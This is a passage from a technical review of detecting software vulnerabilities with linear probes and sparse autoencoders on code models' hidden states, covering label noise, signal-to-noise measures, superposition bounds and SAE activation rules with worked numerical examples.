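The bottom rows are the least certain because they depend on the extreme tail of the safe functions' scores, where real data often depart from a normal curve. The probe's 25% precision is for one lenient threshold and is probably not its maximum. A stricter threshold would raise precision but greatly reduce recall. Changing the threshold would not make the probe match the full SAGE system, which has 82% precision and 78% recall.

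The usual alternative, the ROC curve, plots recall against FPR. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that it can mislead when positives are rare. In the table, lowering the FPR from 3.3% to 0.7% raises precision from 47% to 69%, but this change would cover less than 3% of the ROC plot's width. A precision-recall curve, however, holds for only one prevalence. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) therefore recommends drawing it for the proportion of positives expected in use, and possibly for several others.

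### How wrong labels limit measured precision

Even a perfect detector can score badly if the labels are wrong. Suppose a test set has 1,000 functions labelled vulnerable and 17,000 labelled safe. Only 400 of the first group are vulnerable, and 170 of the second group (1%) contain an undiscovered flaw. A perfect detector flags the 570 functions with real flaws. According to the labels, 400 of these flags are right and 170 are wrong, so measured precision is 70% and measured recall is 40%.

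The hidden flaws limit the perfect detector's measured precision. If there were none, its precision would be 100% however many "vulnerable" labels were wrong, and those errors would lower only its recall. Because there are hidden flaws, wrong "vulnerable" labels also lower the limit on precision. It would be 85% if all 1,000 of those labels were right.

Wrong "vulnerable" labels lower an imperfect detector's measured precision even if the functions labelled safe have no hidden flaws. For example, a detector that catches 77% of truly vulnerable functions and flags 13.5% of safe ones, including those wrongly labelled vulnerable, has 25% precision when there is one vulnerable function for every 17 safe ones. If only 40% of the "vulnerable" labels are right, it flags 39% of the functions with that label, and its measured precision at the same labelled ratio falls to about 15%.

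Several teams have estimated how many "vulnerable" labels are correct. Ding and colleagues took their 25% figure for BigVul from *DiverseVul* (2023), which introduced another large C/C++ dataset and estimated that 60% of its "vulnerable" labels were correct. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) and *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) describe further manual checks. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild the historical programs and try to trigger the flaws behind all 35,849 "vulnerable" labels in three datasets.

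| Source | BigVul | Devign (CodeXGLUE) | DiverseVul | PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DiverseVul* | 25% | – | 60% | – |
| Ding and colleagues | – | 24% | – | 86–92% |
| *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* | 54% | 80% | – | – |
| *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* | 39% | 47% | 65% | – |
| Zhang and Chen (confirmed by a triggered flaw) | 40% | – | 56% | 92% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the criterion for accepting a label. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* accepts a label if the function is relevant to the reported vulnerability. *DiverseVul* rejects it if the flaw can't be recognised from that function alone. Zhang and Chen's figures are minimums, because the agents reached no verdict on 16% of BigVul's labels and 34% of DiverseVul's. The agents rejected 43% of BigVul's labels but only 1.5% of PrimeVul's. For example, BigVul labels as vulnerable all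 four functions changed by one commit to the compression library zstd. One lacked a check on the output buffer's size, but the changes to the other three only added debugging messages. Two reviewers who didn't know the agents' verdicts examined 581 cases and agreed with at least 90% of the verdicts of each kind in every dataset.

None of these figures measures how many "safe" functions contain a flaw, which is the quantity that sets the ceiling. "Safe" usually means only that nobody has reported a vulnerability. *Beyond the Diff* (2026), which presents a dataset of 503,332 functions, lists undiscovered flaws in untouched functions among its limitations. The 1% in the example above is therefore only an illustration.

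Wrong labels can also inflate precision if the training set contains the same kind of error. Zhang and Chen trained LineVul, a detector based on CodeBERT, on BigVul's original labels. Its precision was 91% on the original test labels and 47% on the corrected ones, while its AUROC stayed at 0.96. When they removed the relabelled functions from the test set instead of counting them as safe, precision was 76%. So roughly 15 points of the drop came with the smaller number of vulnerable functions, and 29 came from alarms on the relabelled functions. LineVul had apparently learned to recognise functions that security commits change.

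Shan and colleagues' version of BigVul keeps the original labels, so the probe and the full system may have learned the same thing. But those labels can't explain why the probe reaches only 25%, since the full system reaches 82% on them.

### Threshold problem or ranking problem?

A simple test is to decide on the lowest acceptable recall and precision, then try every threshold on held-out functions. If the held-out set has the wrong prevalence, the precision formula can adjust for it. With k safe functions per vulnerable one, the target is an FPR of at most

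recall × (1 − precision) / (precision × k)

To reach 77% recall and 80% precision, a probe can flag at most 1.1% of safe functions when there are 17 for each vulnerable one, and at most 0.4% when there are 44. If some threshold meets the target, correcting the intercept or moving the threshold will fix the probe, though the chosen threshold then needs to be confirmed on functions that weren't used to choose it. If no threshold meets the target, too many safe functions score above vulnerable ones, and shifting the intercept can't change the order of the scores.

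Ding and colleagues' results on PrimeVul show that the fine-tuned code models they tested rank vulnerable functions poorly. With the FPR capped at 0.5%, the best of five models still missed 89% of vulnerable functions. Their test set has about 36 non-vulnerable functions for each vulnerable one, so this corresponds to a precision of 38%. When they trained one of the models with errors on vulnerable functions weighted up to 40 times as heavily, it still missed about 90%.

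These networks were fully fine-tuned and could combine features non-linearly, so a ranking problem isn't specific to linear probes. Possible causes include entanglement, wrong training labels, too few examples, a poor pooling rule, or a flaw that depends on code outside the function.

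## How other content in the hidden state limits a linear probe

Shan and colleagues attribute their linear probe's low precision to the hidden state mostly reflecting what a function does and only slightly whether it has a flaw. The information about what a function does could vary so much between functions that it hides the signal of a flaw. It could also share dimensions with that signal, because the backbone encodes more concepts than its hidden state has dimensions. Or the hidden states could contain information about which of two similar functions is riskier, but little about how risky either one is by itself. Sparse features would help in only some of these cases.

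### Signal Submersion

Shan and colleagues call their explanation Signal Submersion. At each layer they compute s, the mean hidden state of all functions, and v, the mean for vulnerable functions minus the mean for safe ones. They then write each function's hidden state as

h = s + αv + r

where α is the function's position along v and r is whatever remains. They treat s as the functional content that all the code shares and v as the vulnerability signal. In the deeper layers of four backbones, the length of v is less than 5% of the length of s. They think attention is the cause. Attention builds each token's new state from a weighted sum over the preceding tokens, so the few tokens around a bug count for little among hundreds of ordinary ones. They conclude that a classifier on the last layer will either fall back on the majority class or pick up coding style instead of vulnerability.

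The 5% ratio doesn't support that conclusion. Since s is the same for every function, it adds the same amount to every score, and the probe's intercept can absorb it:

w·h + b = w·(h − s) + (b + w·s)

Standardising the hidden states removes s even before the fit. Variation within the classes limits a probe, and the ratio of v to s does not measure that variation. If safe functions average 100 on some coordinate and vulnerable ones average 101, the ratio is about 1%. With a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class, a threshold of 100.5 separates the classes almost perfectly. If the standard deviation were 10, the classes would overlap almost completely, although the ratio would be the same.

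The paper's other statistic, a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), accounts for variation within each class. Shan and colleagues project every hidden state onto v, then divide the squared distance between the two projected class means by the sum of the two projected variances. When the variances are equal, the SNR is half the square of d-prime. The SNR peaks in the middle layers and falls towards the last ones. SAGE's detection performance follows a similar curve, peaking at layers 4 to 8 of CodeLlama-7B on BigVul.

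Melo and colleagues found a flatter version of this curve with linear probes on other data. For CodeLlama-7B, the probes' AUROC was 0.610 at layer 3, 0.644 at layer 11 and 0.578 at layer 27. So a probe on the last layers probably loses part of the signal. Using a middle layer instead would remedy this, and is as easy with a linear probe as with an SAE.

The SNR is also limited because it measures separation only along v. A trained probe can use any direction, and v may be far from the best one.

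### Subtracting the background

If both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear direction reaches a d-prime of

d′² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

where δ is the difference between the class means, the same vector as v. Neuroscientists use this formula to measure how much the activity of many neurons reveals about a stimulus. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* calls it linear Fisher information, and *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* relates it to the d-prime of a linear decoder that tells two stimuli apart.

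An example like the earlier one about code length, but with numbers for the background and the noise, shows how much the direction can matter:

h₁ = signal + background + noise
h₂ = background

The signal is 1 for vulnerable functions and 0 for safe ones. The background, which could be the amount of memory handling in a function, has a standard deviation of 5 and is unrelated to the label. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The class means then differ by δ = (1, 0), and the rows of Σ are (25.25, 25) and (25, 25).

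| | Weights on h₁ and h₂ | Gap between class means | Standard deviation | d-prime | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1, 0 | 1 | 5.02 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Best linear probe | 1, −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.92 |

Subtracting h₂ from h₁ removes the background and raises the SNR from 0.02 to 2, a hundredfold gain without any sparse features.

Shan and colleagues report that SAGE raised the SNR 12.7-fold on PreciseBugs compared with the best layer of the raw hidden states, which is a factor of about 3.6 in d-prime. But the comparison is with the difference of means, so it doesn't show that SAGE separates the classes better than the best linear probe would. The gain also didn't produce a good detector on that dataset. SAGE with CodeLlama-7B has a recall of 68% and a false positive rate of 58%, which corresponds to a d-prime of only about 0.25 if the scores are normally distributed.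 Either the SNR was very small to begin with or the gain didn't carry over to the test files.

In the example, the best probe puts a large weight on h₂, which contains no signal. Anyone interpreting the weights directly would conclude that memory handling makes a function safer. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* warns about this problem in brain imaging, where correlations among the inputs also affect a linear classifier's weights. Its remedy is to multiply the weights by the inputs' covariance matrix. Here that gives a vector proportional to (1, 0), which shows that only h₁ contains signal.

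Fitting a probe to real data may not produce the best weights. On standardised coordinates, the best probe in the example needs weights of about 20 and −20, while a probe that uses h₁ alone needs a weight of only 0.2, so a strong L2 penalty favours the second, worse probe. Having too few examples can also lead to poor weights. The covariance matrix of CodeLlama-7B's 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and Shan and colleagues' BigVul training set has 16,296 functions. Their linear probe is an L2-regularised logistic regression, so the penalty or a shortage of data could explain part of its poor ranking.

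### When subtraction doesn't work

Subtraction works only if some part of the hidden state carries the background without the signal and with little noise. If h₂ had its own noise, with a standard deviation of 1, the best d-prime in the example would fall from 2 to 0.91. With a standard deviation of 5, it would fall to 0.28, hardly better than the d-prime from the difference of means.

Subtraction is impossible when the unwanted variation lies exactly along δ. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* gives the formula for this case. If the covariance matrix is Σ₀ + εδδᵀ, where ε is the strength of the variation along δ, then

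d′² = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

where I₀ is the value of d′² without that variation. However large I₀ becomes, d′² never exceeds 1/ε. Suppose the signal in the example varied within each class with a standard deviation of 1. Then ε would be 1, and the best d-prime would fall from 2 to 0.89. Adding more coordinates could never raise it above 1. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* describes this kind of noise as looking exactly like the signal, so that averaging over more neurons doesn't remove it.

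*The Sign Rule and Beyond* finds that many patterns of correlation between neurons allow a decoder to cancel noise completely, but that later processing can't remove noise already present in the neurons' input. Code could easily produce similar noise, since some functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them. A safe function with the same text would have the same hidden state, so neither a probe nor an SAE could tell the two apart.

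Shan and colleagues also report that the SNR of ordinary fine-tuned models levels off between 7 and 34 billion parameters. Noise along the signal direction would cause such a plateau, as would a fixed share of wrong labels.

If background variation is the main problem, a sparse method can offer only a limited improvement over a linear probe. When both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the best linear probe is also the best possible classifier on h, and an SAE's latents add no information because they are computed from h. Sparse features could still help if the distributions have another shape, for example if one kind of flaw forms its own small cluster. They could also help when labels are scarce, because an SAE can learn the background variation from unlabelled code.

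An SAE can also lose the signal. In the two-coordinate example, the signal accounts for about 0.5% of the total variance when half the functions are vulnerable, so an SAE trained only to reconstruct h could drop it with almost no increase in error. Shan and colleagues make the same point about faint signals, so they include the vulnerability label in SAGE's training. An unsupervised SAE should therefore have no clear advantage over a well-tuned linear probe on the same layer, and it might do worse.

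### More concepts than dimensions

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers can have only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. A code model probably distinguishes many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, it represents them with overlapping directions, which works as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Concepts are linearly represented if the hidden state is a sum of directions aⱼ, each multiplied by its concept's value zⱼ. They are linearly readable (the paper says "accessible") if each concept i also has a probe vector bᵢ whose product with h is close to zᵢ. That product is

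bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other concepts. This sum is the interference. Overlapping directions don't cause interference by themselves. As long as the directions are linearly independent, each probe vector can be at right angles to every direction except its own, which is a general form of the subtraction in the earlier example. With more concepts than dimensions, the directions can't all be independent, and some interference remains.

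The smallest case represents two rarely active concepts with a single number, h = z₁ − z₂. The positive part of h gives z₁ and the negative part gives z₂, except when both are active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that a decoder that splits h at zero in this way recovers nearly all the variance of both concepts as they become rarer. The best linear decoder explains only half. But a linear probe with a threshold is good at deciding whether z₁ is active, so poor linear recovery of a value doesn't always mean poor classification.

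Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions d are needed to read all m concepts linearly when up to k of them are active. To keep the error below ε, it is enough for every overlap to be below ε/k, because at most k overlaps can add up. Random directions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is why d has to grow with the square of k:

| Method | Dimensions, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Linear readout, enough | k² log m |
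| Linear readout, at least | (k² / log k) log(m/k) |
| Nonlinear recovery, enough | k log(m/k) |

One nonlinear method, basis pursuit, considers every set of concept values that would produce h and picks the one with the smallest total activity.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to a million concepts with 100 active at once. Nonlinear recovery then needs about 920 dimensions, and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

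The 20,000 figure leaves out constant factors, so it shows how the requirement grows but isn't a proven minimum. At these sizes, Garg and colleagues' lower bound for reading exact values applies only to errors above 2.24, which makes it useless for concepts whose values lie between −1 and 1. They prove a similar bound for yes/no concepts, where the probe's output only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold, but that bound also has an unspecified constant.

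All of these linear bounds also require the readout to work for every possible combination of active concepts. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that about k log m dimensions are enough if the directions are random and the readout only has to work on a typical input. The requirement then grows in proportion to k rather than k².

A vulnerability probe reads only one concept, which is easier still. Suppose 100 other concepts are active, each with a value of 1, and all directions are random. In 4,096 dimensions, the interference on one probe has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. A concept with a value of 1 then has a d-prime of 6.4. The CodeLlama probe on BigVul has a d-prime of about 1.8 if its scores are normally distributed. Random interference could explain a d-prime that low only if the vulnerability concept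 were much weaker than the others, with a value near 0.3.

Reading every concept is much harder. With a threshold of 0.5, about 0.07% of inactive concepts would pass by chance. Among a million concepts, that is roughly 700 false detections, compared with 100 true ones. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) shows that a layer can have a tiny expected share of errors and still fail on most inputs. It also warns that counting dimensions isn't enough to identify the mechanism, so 4,096 falling between 920 and 20,000 doesn't show that superposition is what limits the vulnerability probe.

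Directions in a trained model aren't random, though. Vompa notes that concepts that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. The directions for "copies into a buffer" and "copies into a buffer without a check" could be similar too, and a probe for the second would then also respond to the first.

Superposition can also bend the boundary between yes and no cases, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate with three concepts in two dimensions. Suppose the concepts have directions a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. At most two concepts are active at once, each with a value zᵢ between 0 and 1, and the answer is yes if z₁ is above 0.5.

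| Active concepts | Hidden state | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ = 0.6, z₂ = 1 | (0.1, 0.87) | yes |
| z₁ = 0.6, z₃ = 1 | (0.1, −0.87) | yes |
| none | (0, 0) | no |
| z₁ = 0.4 | (0.4, 0) | no |

The midpoint of the two yes cases is (0.1, 0), which lies between the two no cases, so no straight line can separate yes from no. But each hidden state has only one explanation with at most two active concepts. A nonlinear method that searches for the sparsest explanation can therefore recover z₁ exactly.

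An ordinary SAE doesn't carry out such a search. Each latent is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates plus a constant, with low values set to zero. It is therefore a linear probe with a cutoff, and Garg and colleagues prove that adding a constant and a cutoff doesn't get around the bound for yes/no concepts. Vompa concludes that standard SAEs have the same limits as linear decoders and proposes an SAE that refines its estimate over several steps. But an SAE probe that combines many latents is a nonlinear function of h, and Garg and colleagues leave such decoders as an open question.

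If superposition is the main problem, an SAE probe could beat a linear probe, but a single latent shouldn't. The size of the gain would depend on how well the SAE's dictionary matches the backbone's directions. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, an iterative search given the true directions recovered the concepts almost perfectly, even for combinations absent from training. Given an SAE's learned directions, it did hardly better than the SAE's encoder. A small neural network on the hidden state might also recover some of the lost accuracy, since the linear probe would be limited by its straight boundary rather than by a lack of information.

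### Ranking pairs without classifying functions

Melo and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on pairs of C functions from before and after a security fix. At each layer, they use the difference between class means on the training pairs as a direction, then count how often the vulnerable version of a test pair lies further along it than the fixed version. On DeltaSecommits, the vulnerable version was further along in 87–88% of pairs from layer 3 to layer 23 and in 70% at layer 27, where guessing would give 50%. The direction barely changed between layers 3 and 23. Averaged over those layers, the rate ranged from 83% to 86% across groups of models.

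A direction fitted on one family of bugs, such as memory errors, also ranked 84% of pairs from other families correctly on average, although accuracy was lower for injection flaws, at 70–75%.

On isolated functions, the best AUROC for telling vulnerable code from fixed code was 0.648, against a median of 0.877 for telling two bug types apart. Melo and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is easier to read as a relation ("A is riskier than B") than as a property of a single function. The size of the gap depends on which bug types are compared. Types that occur in different kinds of code were easy to tell apart, but closely related memory errors scored between 0.58 and 0.72, about the same as vulnerable and fixed code.

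Ordinary background variation could produce the same pattern without any special relational encoding, because two versions of a function share nearly all of their background and comparing them cancels it. In the two-coordinate example, the difference of means would rank 92% of such pairs correctly but reach an AUROC of only 0.56 on isolated functions. The same reasoning implies that the two versions in Melo and colleagues' results share about 89% of the variance in the score. This is a rough estimate because it assumes normal distributions and treats the pair ranking and the AUROC as if they came from the same score.

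A linear probe on isolated functions could still do well if it learned to subtract the background, but the study's design may prevent this. Before fitting the classifier, Melo and colleagues use PCA to reduce each hidden state to 50 components, which retain 61% of the variance. In the two-coordinate example, the useful direction, h₁ − h₂, has almost no variance. Keeping only the first component would discard it and reduce d-prime from 2 to 0.1. Melo and colleagues found that using 100 components changed AUROC by less than 0.01, but those could also miss a direction with very little variance. A linear probe on the full hidden state might therefore exceed 0.648.

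Melo and colleagues also trained a small neural network with 64 hidden units on the same representations. Its best AUROC was 0.635 to 0.644 across the models, no better than the linear probe's. This is some evidence that a curved boundary isn't all that limits the linear probe, since a nonlinear classifier should be able to follow a curve. The evidence isn't decisive, because a network this small may miss a complicated boundary and can't recover information that earlier processing has removed. Melo and colleagues say that larger networks or learned pooling might do better, and they did not test any sparse methods.

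To test whether the probes relied on code length, Melo and colleagues removed the part of each hidden state that length predicts, as Di Cicco did. The best AUROC for each of the eight models was then between 0.641 and 0.657, essentially unchanged, so length doesn't explain why the probes beat chance on isolated functions. These figures don't cover the ranking of pairs, so it is unclear how much of the 87–88% on that task depends on length.

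The AUROC also depends on the experimental setup. Keeping both versions of a function in the same fold raised it by 0.055 with last-token pooling and by 0.016 with mean pooling. The choice of pooling rule had a larger effect, 0.117. If that is the gain from using the mean instead of the last token, which SAGE uses, a last-token probe would score only about 0.53.

Melo and colleagues also note that they studied only C code and open models of up to 15 billion parameters, and gave the models no instructions or surrounding code. The most serious concern is that every pair consists of code before and after an edit, so the direction may partly reflect editing in general. This is plausible because Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes did little better than guessing on pairs where the fix had removed code. To separate the effect of editing from that of security, researchers would need similar pairs from edits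 unrelated to security. Such data are scarce, and the one C++ refactoring dataset that Melo and colleagues mention has only 16 examples.

A difference in the data can explain why the CodeLlama probe has an estimated AUROC of about 0.90 on BigVul while the AUROC on isolated functions is low. Most safe functions in BigVul come from different parts of the code than the vulnerable ones and do different things, so their general content can help a probe predict the label. In paired data, which matches each vulnerable function with its repaired version, the same content occurs equally often with both labels and acts only as noise.

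If Melo and colleagues are right, sparse features shouldn't help much when a probe is given only one function from a before-and-after pair, because encoding its hidden state as sparse features doesn't supply the other version for comparison. An SAE probe should then stay near an AUROC of 0.65 on such data, provided both versions of each function are in the same fold. A much higher score would count against their explanation. Sparse features could be more useful in code review, where both versions are available and the difference between their latents might show what an edit changed.

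## Turning hidden states into sparse features and classifying on them

Building an SAE probe means first training the SAE, usually without labels, and then training a classifier on its latents. SAGE trains both at once, which makes it closer to an ordinary neural network than to a probe.

### Encoding and rebuilding a hidden state

The encoder computes one number per latent, the pre-activation:

u = W_enc h + b_enc

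Each row of the matrix W_enc holds one weight per coordinate of h, as a linear probe does, so each uᵢ is the score of one linear probe. An activation rule then sets most of these scores to zero, which leaves the sparse vector z. The decoder rebuilds the hidden state from z:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the directions dᵢ that make up the dictionary. Most SAEs use one of these activation rules:

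| Rule | Activity zᵢ | What limits the number of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | uᵢ if uᵢ > 0, otherwise 0 | a penalty on total activity |
| TopK | uᵢ if it is among the k largest, otherwise 0 | the choice of k |
| JumpReLU | uᵢ if uᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0 | a learned threshold θᵢ for each latent and a penalty on the number of active latents |

TopK is the easiest to control, but it gives every token exactly k active latents, while with ReLU and JumpReLU the number can vary. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) consider a fixed number probably suboptimal.

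SAEs have many more latents than they use at once. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public collection of TopK SAEs for Qwen models, includes SAEs with about 65,000 latents for hidden states of 4,096 numbers, with 50 or 100 latents active per token, or roughly one in a thousand. An SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) has 2.1 million latents and keeps 64 active. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents, on hidden states from 40 billion tokens of text.

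Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of an SAE's latents were dead, meaning they never activated in 10 million tokens. To reduce this share, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss that trained dead latents to predict what the active ones failed to reconstruct. With both changes, 7% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead.

### Why an L1 penalty shrinks weak activations

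The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between h and ĥ. It gives training no reason to keep latents at zero, so a ReLU SAE also needs a sparsity penalty. The usual one is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all activities multiplied by a constant λ:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The directions dᵢ normally have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could halve every activity and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

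Suppose a hidden state contains a single feature with strength a, so that h = a·d. If the matching latent has activity z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. The penalty therefore lowers every active latent by λ/2, which can nearly erase a weak activation but hardly changes a strong one.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which use an L0 penalty instead. It charges λ for each active latent, whatever its activity:

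L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The best activity for an active latent is now a itself. Setting the latent to zero removes the penalty λ but adds a² to the reconstruction loss, so the latent should be active only if a² is greater than λ. The table compares an L1 penalty at λ = 0.5 with a JumpReLU that has a threshold of 0.25. Both select the same latents.

| True strength | Activity with the L1 penalty | Activity with JumpReLU |
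|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.75 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

JumpReLU preserves the feature with strength 0.3, which L1 nearly erases. It doesn't help the feature with strength 0.2, which falls below the threshold.

The encoder's bias involves a similar trade-off. A latent's pre-activation is often slightly positive even when its feature is absent, and a ReLU lets these false activations through. Lowering the bias removes them, but it also lowers every true activation by the same amount. JumpReLU uses the threshold to decide whether a latent is active, without changing the size of its activation.

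To measure shrinkage in trained SAEs, Gao and colleagues kept each SAE's selection of active latents and recomputed their activities to best reconstruct the hidden state. In ReLU SAEs, the recomputed activities were higher on average, so the L1 penalty had made the original ones too small. TopK SAEs, which need no sparsity penalty, showed no such bias. Correcting the activities closed only part of the gap in reconstruction quality between ReLU and TopK, so ReLU SAEs must also have been choosing worse latents or directions.

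JumpReLU's thresholds are hard to train by gradient descent. A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves every latent unchanged, so the gradient of the loss with respect to that threshold is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues substitute an artificial gradient whenever a pre-activation falls within a narrow window around its threshold.

### From latents to a classifier

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, set out a simple recipe for an SAE probe. They run the encoder on the last token's hidden state for every training example. For each latent, they compute the gap between its mean activity in the two classes:

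gapᵢ = |mean of zᵢ over positives − mean of zᵢ over negatives|

They keep the k latents with the largest gaps, using k = 16 for a probe that is easy to interpret and k = 128 for better performance. They then fit a logistic regression on these latents with the linear probe's loss, but replace the L2 penalty with an L1 penalty, α Σᵢ |wᵢ|. Unlike L2, the L1 penalty can make weights exactly zero, which removes unneeded latents from the classifier. It applies to the classifier's weights, so it doesn't shrink the latents' activities.

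A classifier that uses more than the last token needs a pooling rule, and the order of encoding and pooling matters. Suppose one latent has a pre-activation of 5 on the token where a length check is missing and 0 on the function's other 470 tokens. Averaging the hidden states first gives a pre-activation of about 0.01, which a threshold of 0.75 would set to zero. Encoding every token first and then taking the maximum gives 5. Encoding first is also safer with a ready-made SAE, because it was trained on individual token states, and an average of hundreds of them may not resemble any of the states it was trained on.

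Ranking latents by the gap between their mean activations on vulnerable and safe functions favours latents with large activations. A latent that averages 10 on vulnerable functions and 9 on safe ones has a gap of 1, but if its standard deviation is 10, the classes overlap almost completely. A latent that averages 0.5 and 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a gap of only 0.4 but separates the classes much better. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation corrects the ranking, giving a d-prime of 0.1 for the first latent and 2 for the second. Another option is to fit an L1-penalised logistic regression on all latents and keep those with the largest weights.

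With so many latents, some will separate the training classes by chance. If 65,536 latents were unrelated to the label, independent and roughly normal, the best of them would have a d-prime of about 0.6 in a training set with 100 functions per class. Researchers therefore need to rank the latents again within each training fold, because ranking them once on all the data would let the test labels influence which latents are selected.

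Classifying with only the one latent that represents "vulnerable" often fails. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe one reason, feature absorption, in *A is for Absorption*. In an SAE for the model Gemma-2-2B, they found a latent that was active on words starting with "s" but not on "short". That word had its own latent, whose direction already included part of the "starts with s" direction, so one active latent could replace two and lower the sparsity penalty. They found feature absorption in every language model SAE they tested. Similarly, a latent for unchecked copying could be inactive on calls to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking its length, because a more specific latent is active there. A classifier that uses both latents would catch `strcpy` calls as well as other unchecked copying.

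Kantamneni and colleagues found that their probes improved when they kept more latents and when they chose SAEs with more latents active per token. SAE width made little difference.

### A ready-made dictionary or one trained on code

Training a large SAE is expensive, so many researchers use a published one. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven Qwen models, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) does the same for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Neither collection covers CodeLlama-7B. An SAE fits only the model and layer it was trained on, although it may still work after moderate changes to the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that code correctness features from SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma-2 remained effective in the instruction-tuned version.

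A ready-made SAE was trained without vulnerability labels on far more data than most researchers could process, but its latents mainly describe whatever was common in that data. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a research post, studies how well SAEs capture the direction along which a small Qwen chat model represents refusing a request. SAEs trained on web text couldn't reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable latents, while SAEs trained on chat data for the same model did better. Vulnerable code may pose a similar problem, since memory handling in C makes up little of a general text collection.

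Training an SAE on code doesn't require labelled code. The BigVul training functions contain about 7.7 million tokens, each with its own hidden state, and open-source repositories could supply far more. Fine-tuning an existing SAE takes less data than training one from scratch. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) fine-tuned a general SAE for physics. They used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to find similar passages in a web text collection, then trained on the 13.9 million tokens they retrieved. At the same sparsity, the language model predicted physics text better from this SAE's reconstructions than from those of an SAE fine-tuned on the whole collection.

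A dictionary can also change with the random seed used to train it. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, SAEs with 131,000 latents for one part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features when their seeds differed. A researcher who finds a latent for missing length checks should therefore train a second SAE with a different seed and see whether the latent appears again.

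### A toy case in two dimensions

A small example shows how an SAE probe can succeed where every linear probe fails. The hidden state has two coordinates and contains at most one of three features. The task is to detect the target feature, which points at 0° and has strength 1. The other two features point at +60° and −60° and have strength 3.

The target's hidden state, (1, 0), is the average of the three negative ones, (0, 0), (1.5, 2.6) and (1.5, −2.6). A linear probe's score for the target is therefore the average of its scores for the negatives. That average can't be higher than all three scores, so no linear probe can separate the target from the negatives.

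Suppose an SAE has one latent for each of the three directions. Its encoder projects the hidden state onto them, and a JumpReLU sets values below 0.75 to zero. The classifier's score is z₁ − z₂ − z₃.

| Active feature | Hidden state | Pre-activations u₁, u₂, u₃ | Activities z₁, z₂, z₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| target | (1, 0) | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| +60° | (1.5, 2.6) | 1.5, 3, −1.5 | 1.5, 3, 0 | −1.5 |
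| −60° | (1.5, −2.6) | 1.5, −1.5, 3 | 1.5, 0, 3 | −1.5 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.5 on the score now identifies the target. Without the JumpReLU, the score would be u₁ − u₂ − u₃, which is 0 in all four rows. The separation comes entirely from setting low values to zero before combining the latents. A plain ReLU would also work here with slightly different weights, such as z₁ − 0.6z₂ − 0.6z₃.

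The target's latent doesn't identify the target on its own, because its activity is 1 for the target and 1.5 for the two strong features. Different encoder weights wouldn't fix this. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is only a linear probe with a cutoff. Gao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on a single latent's pre-activation, which is a linear probe whose direction the dictionary had already fixed. An SAE probe with these activation rules can therefore beat the best linear probe only by combining latents.

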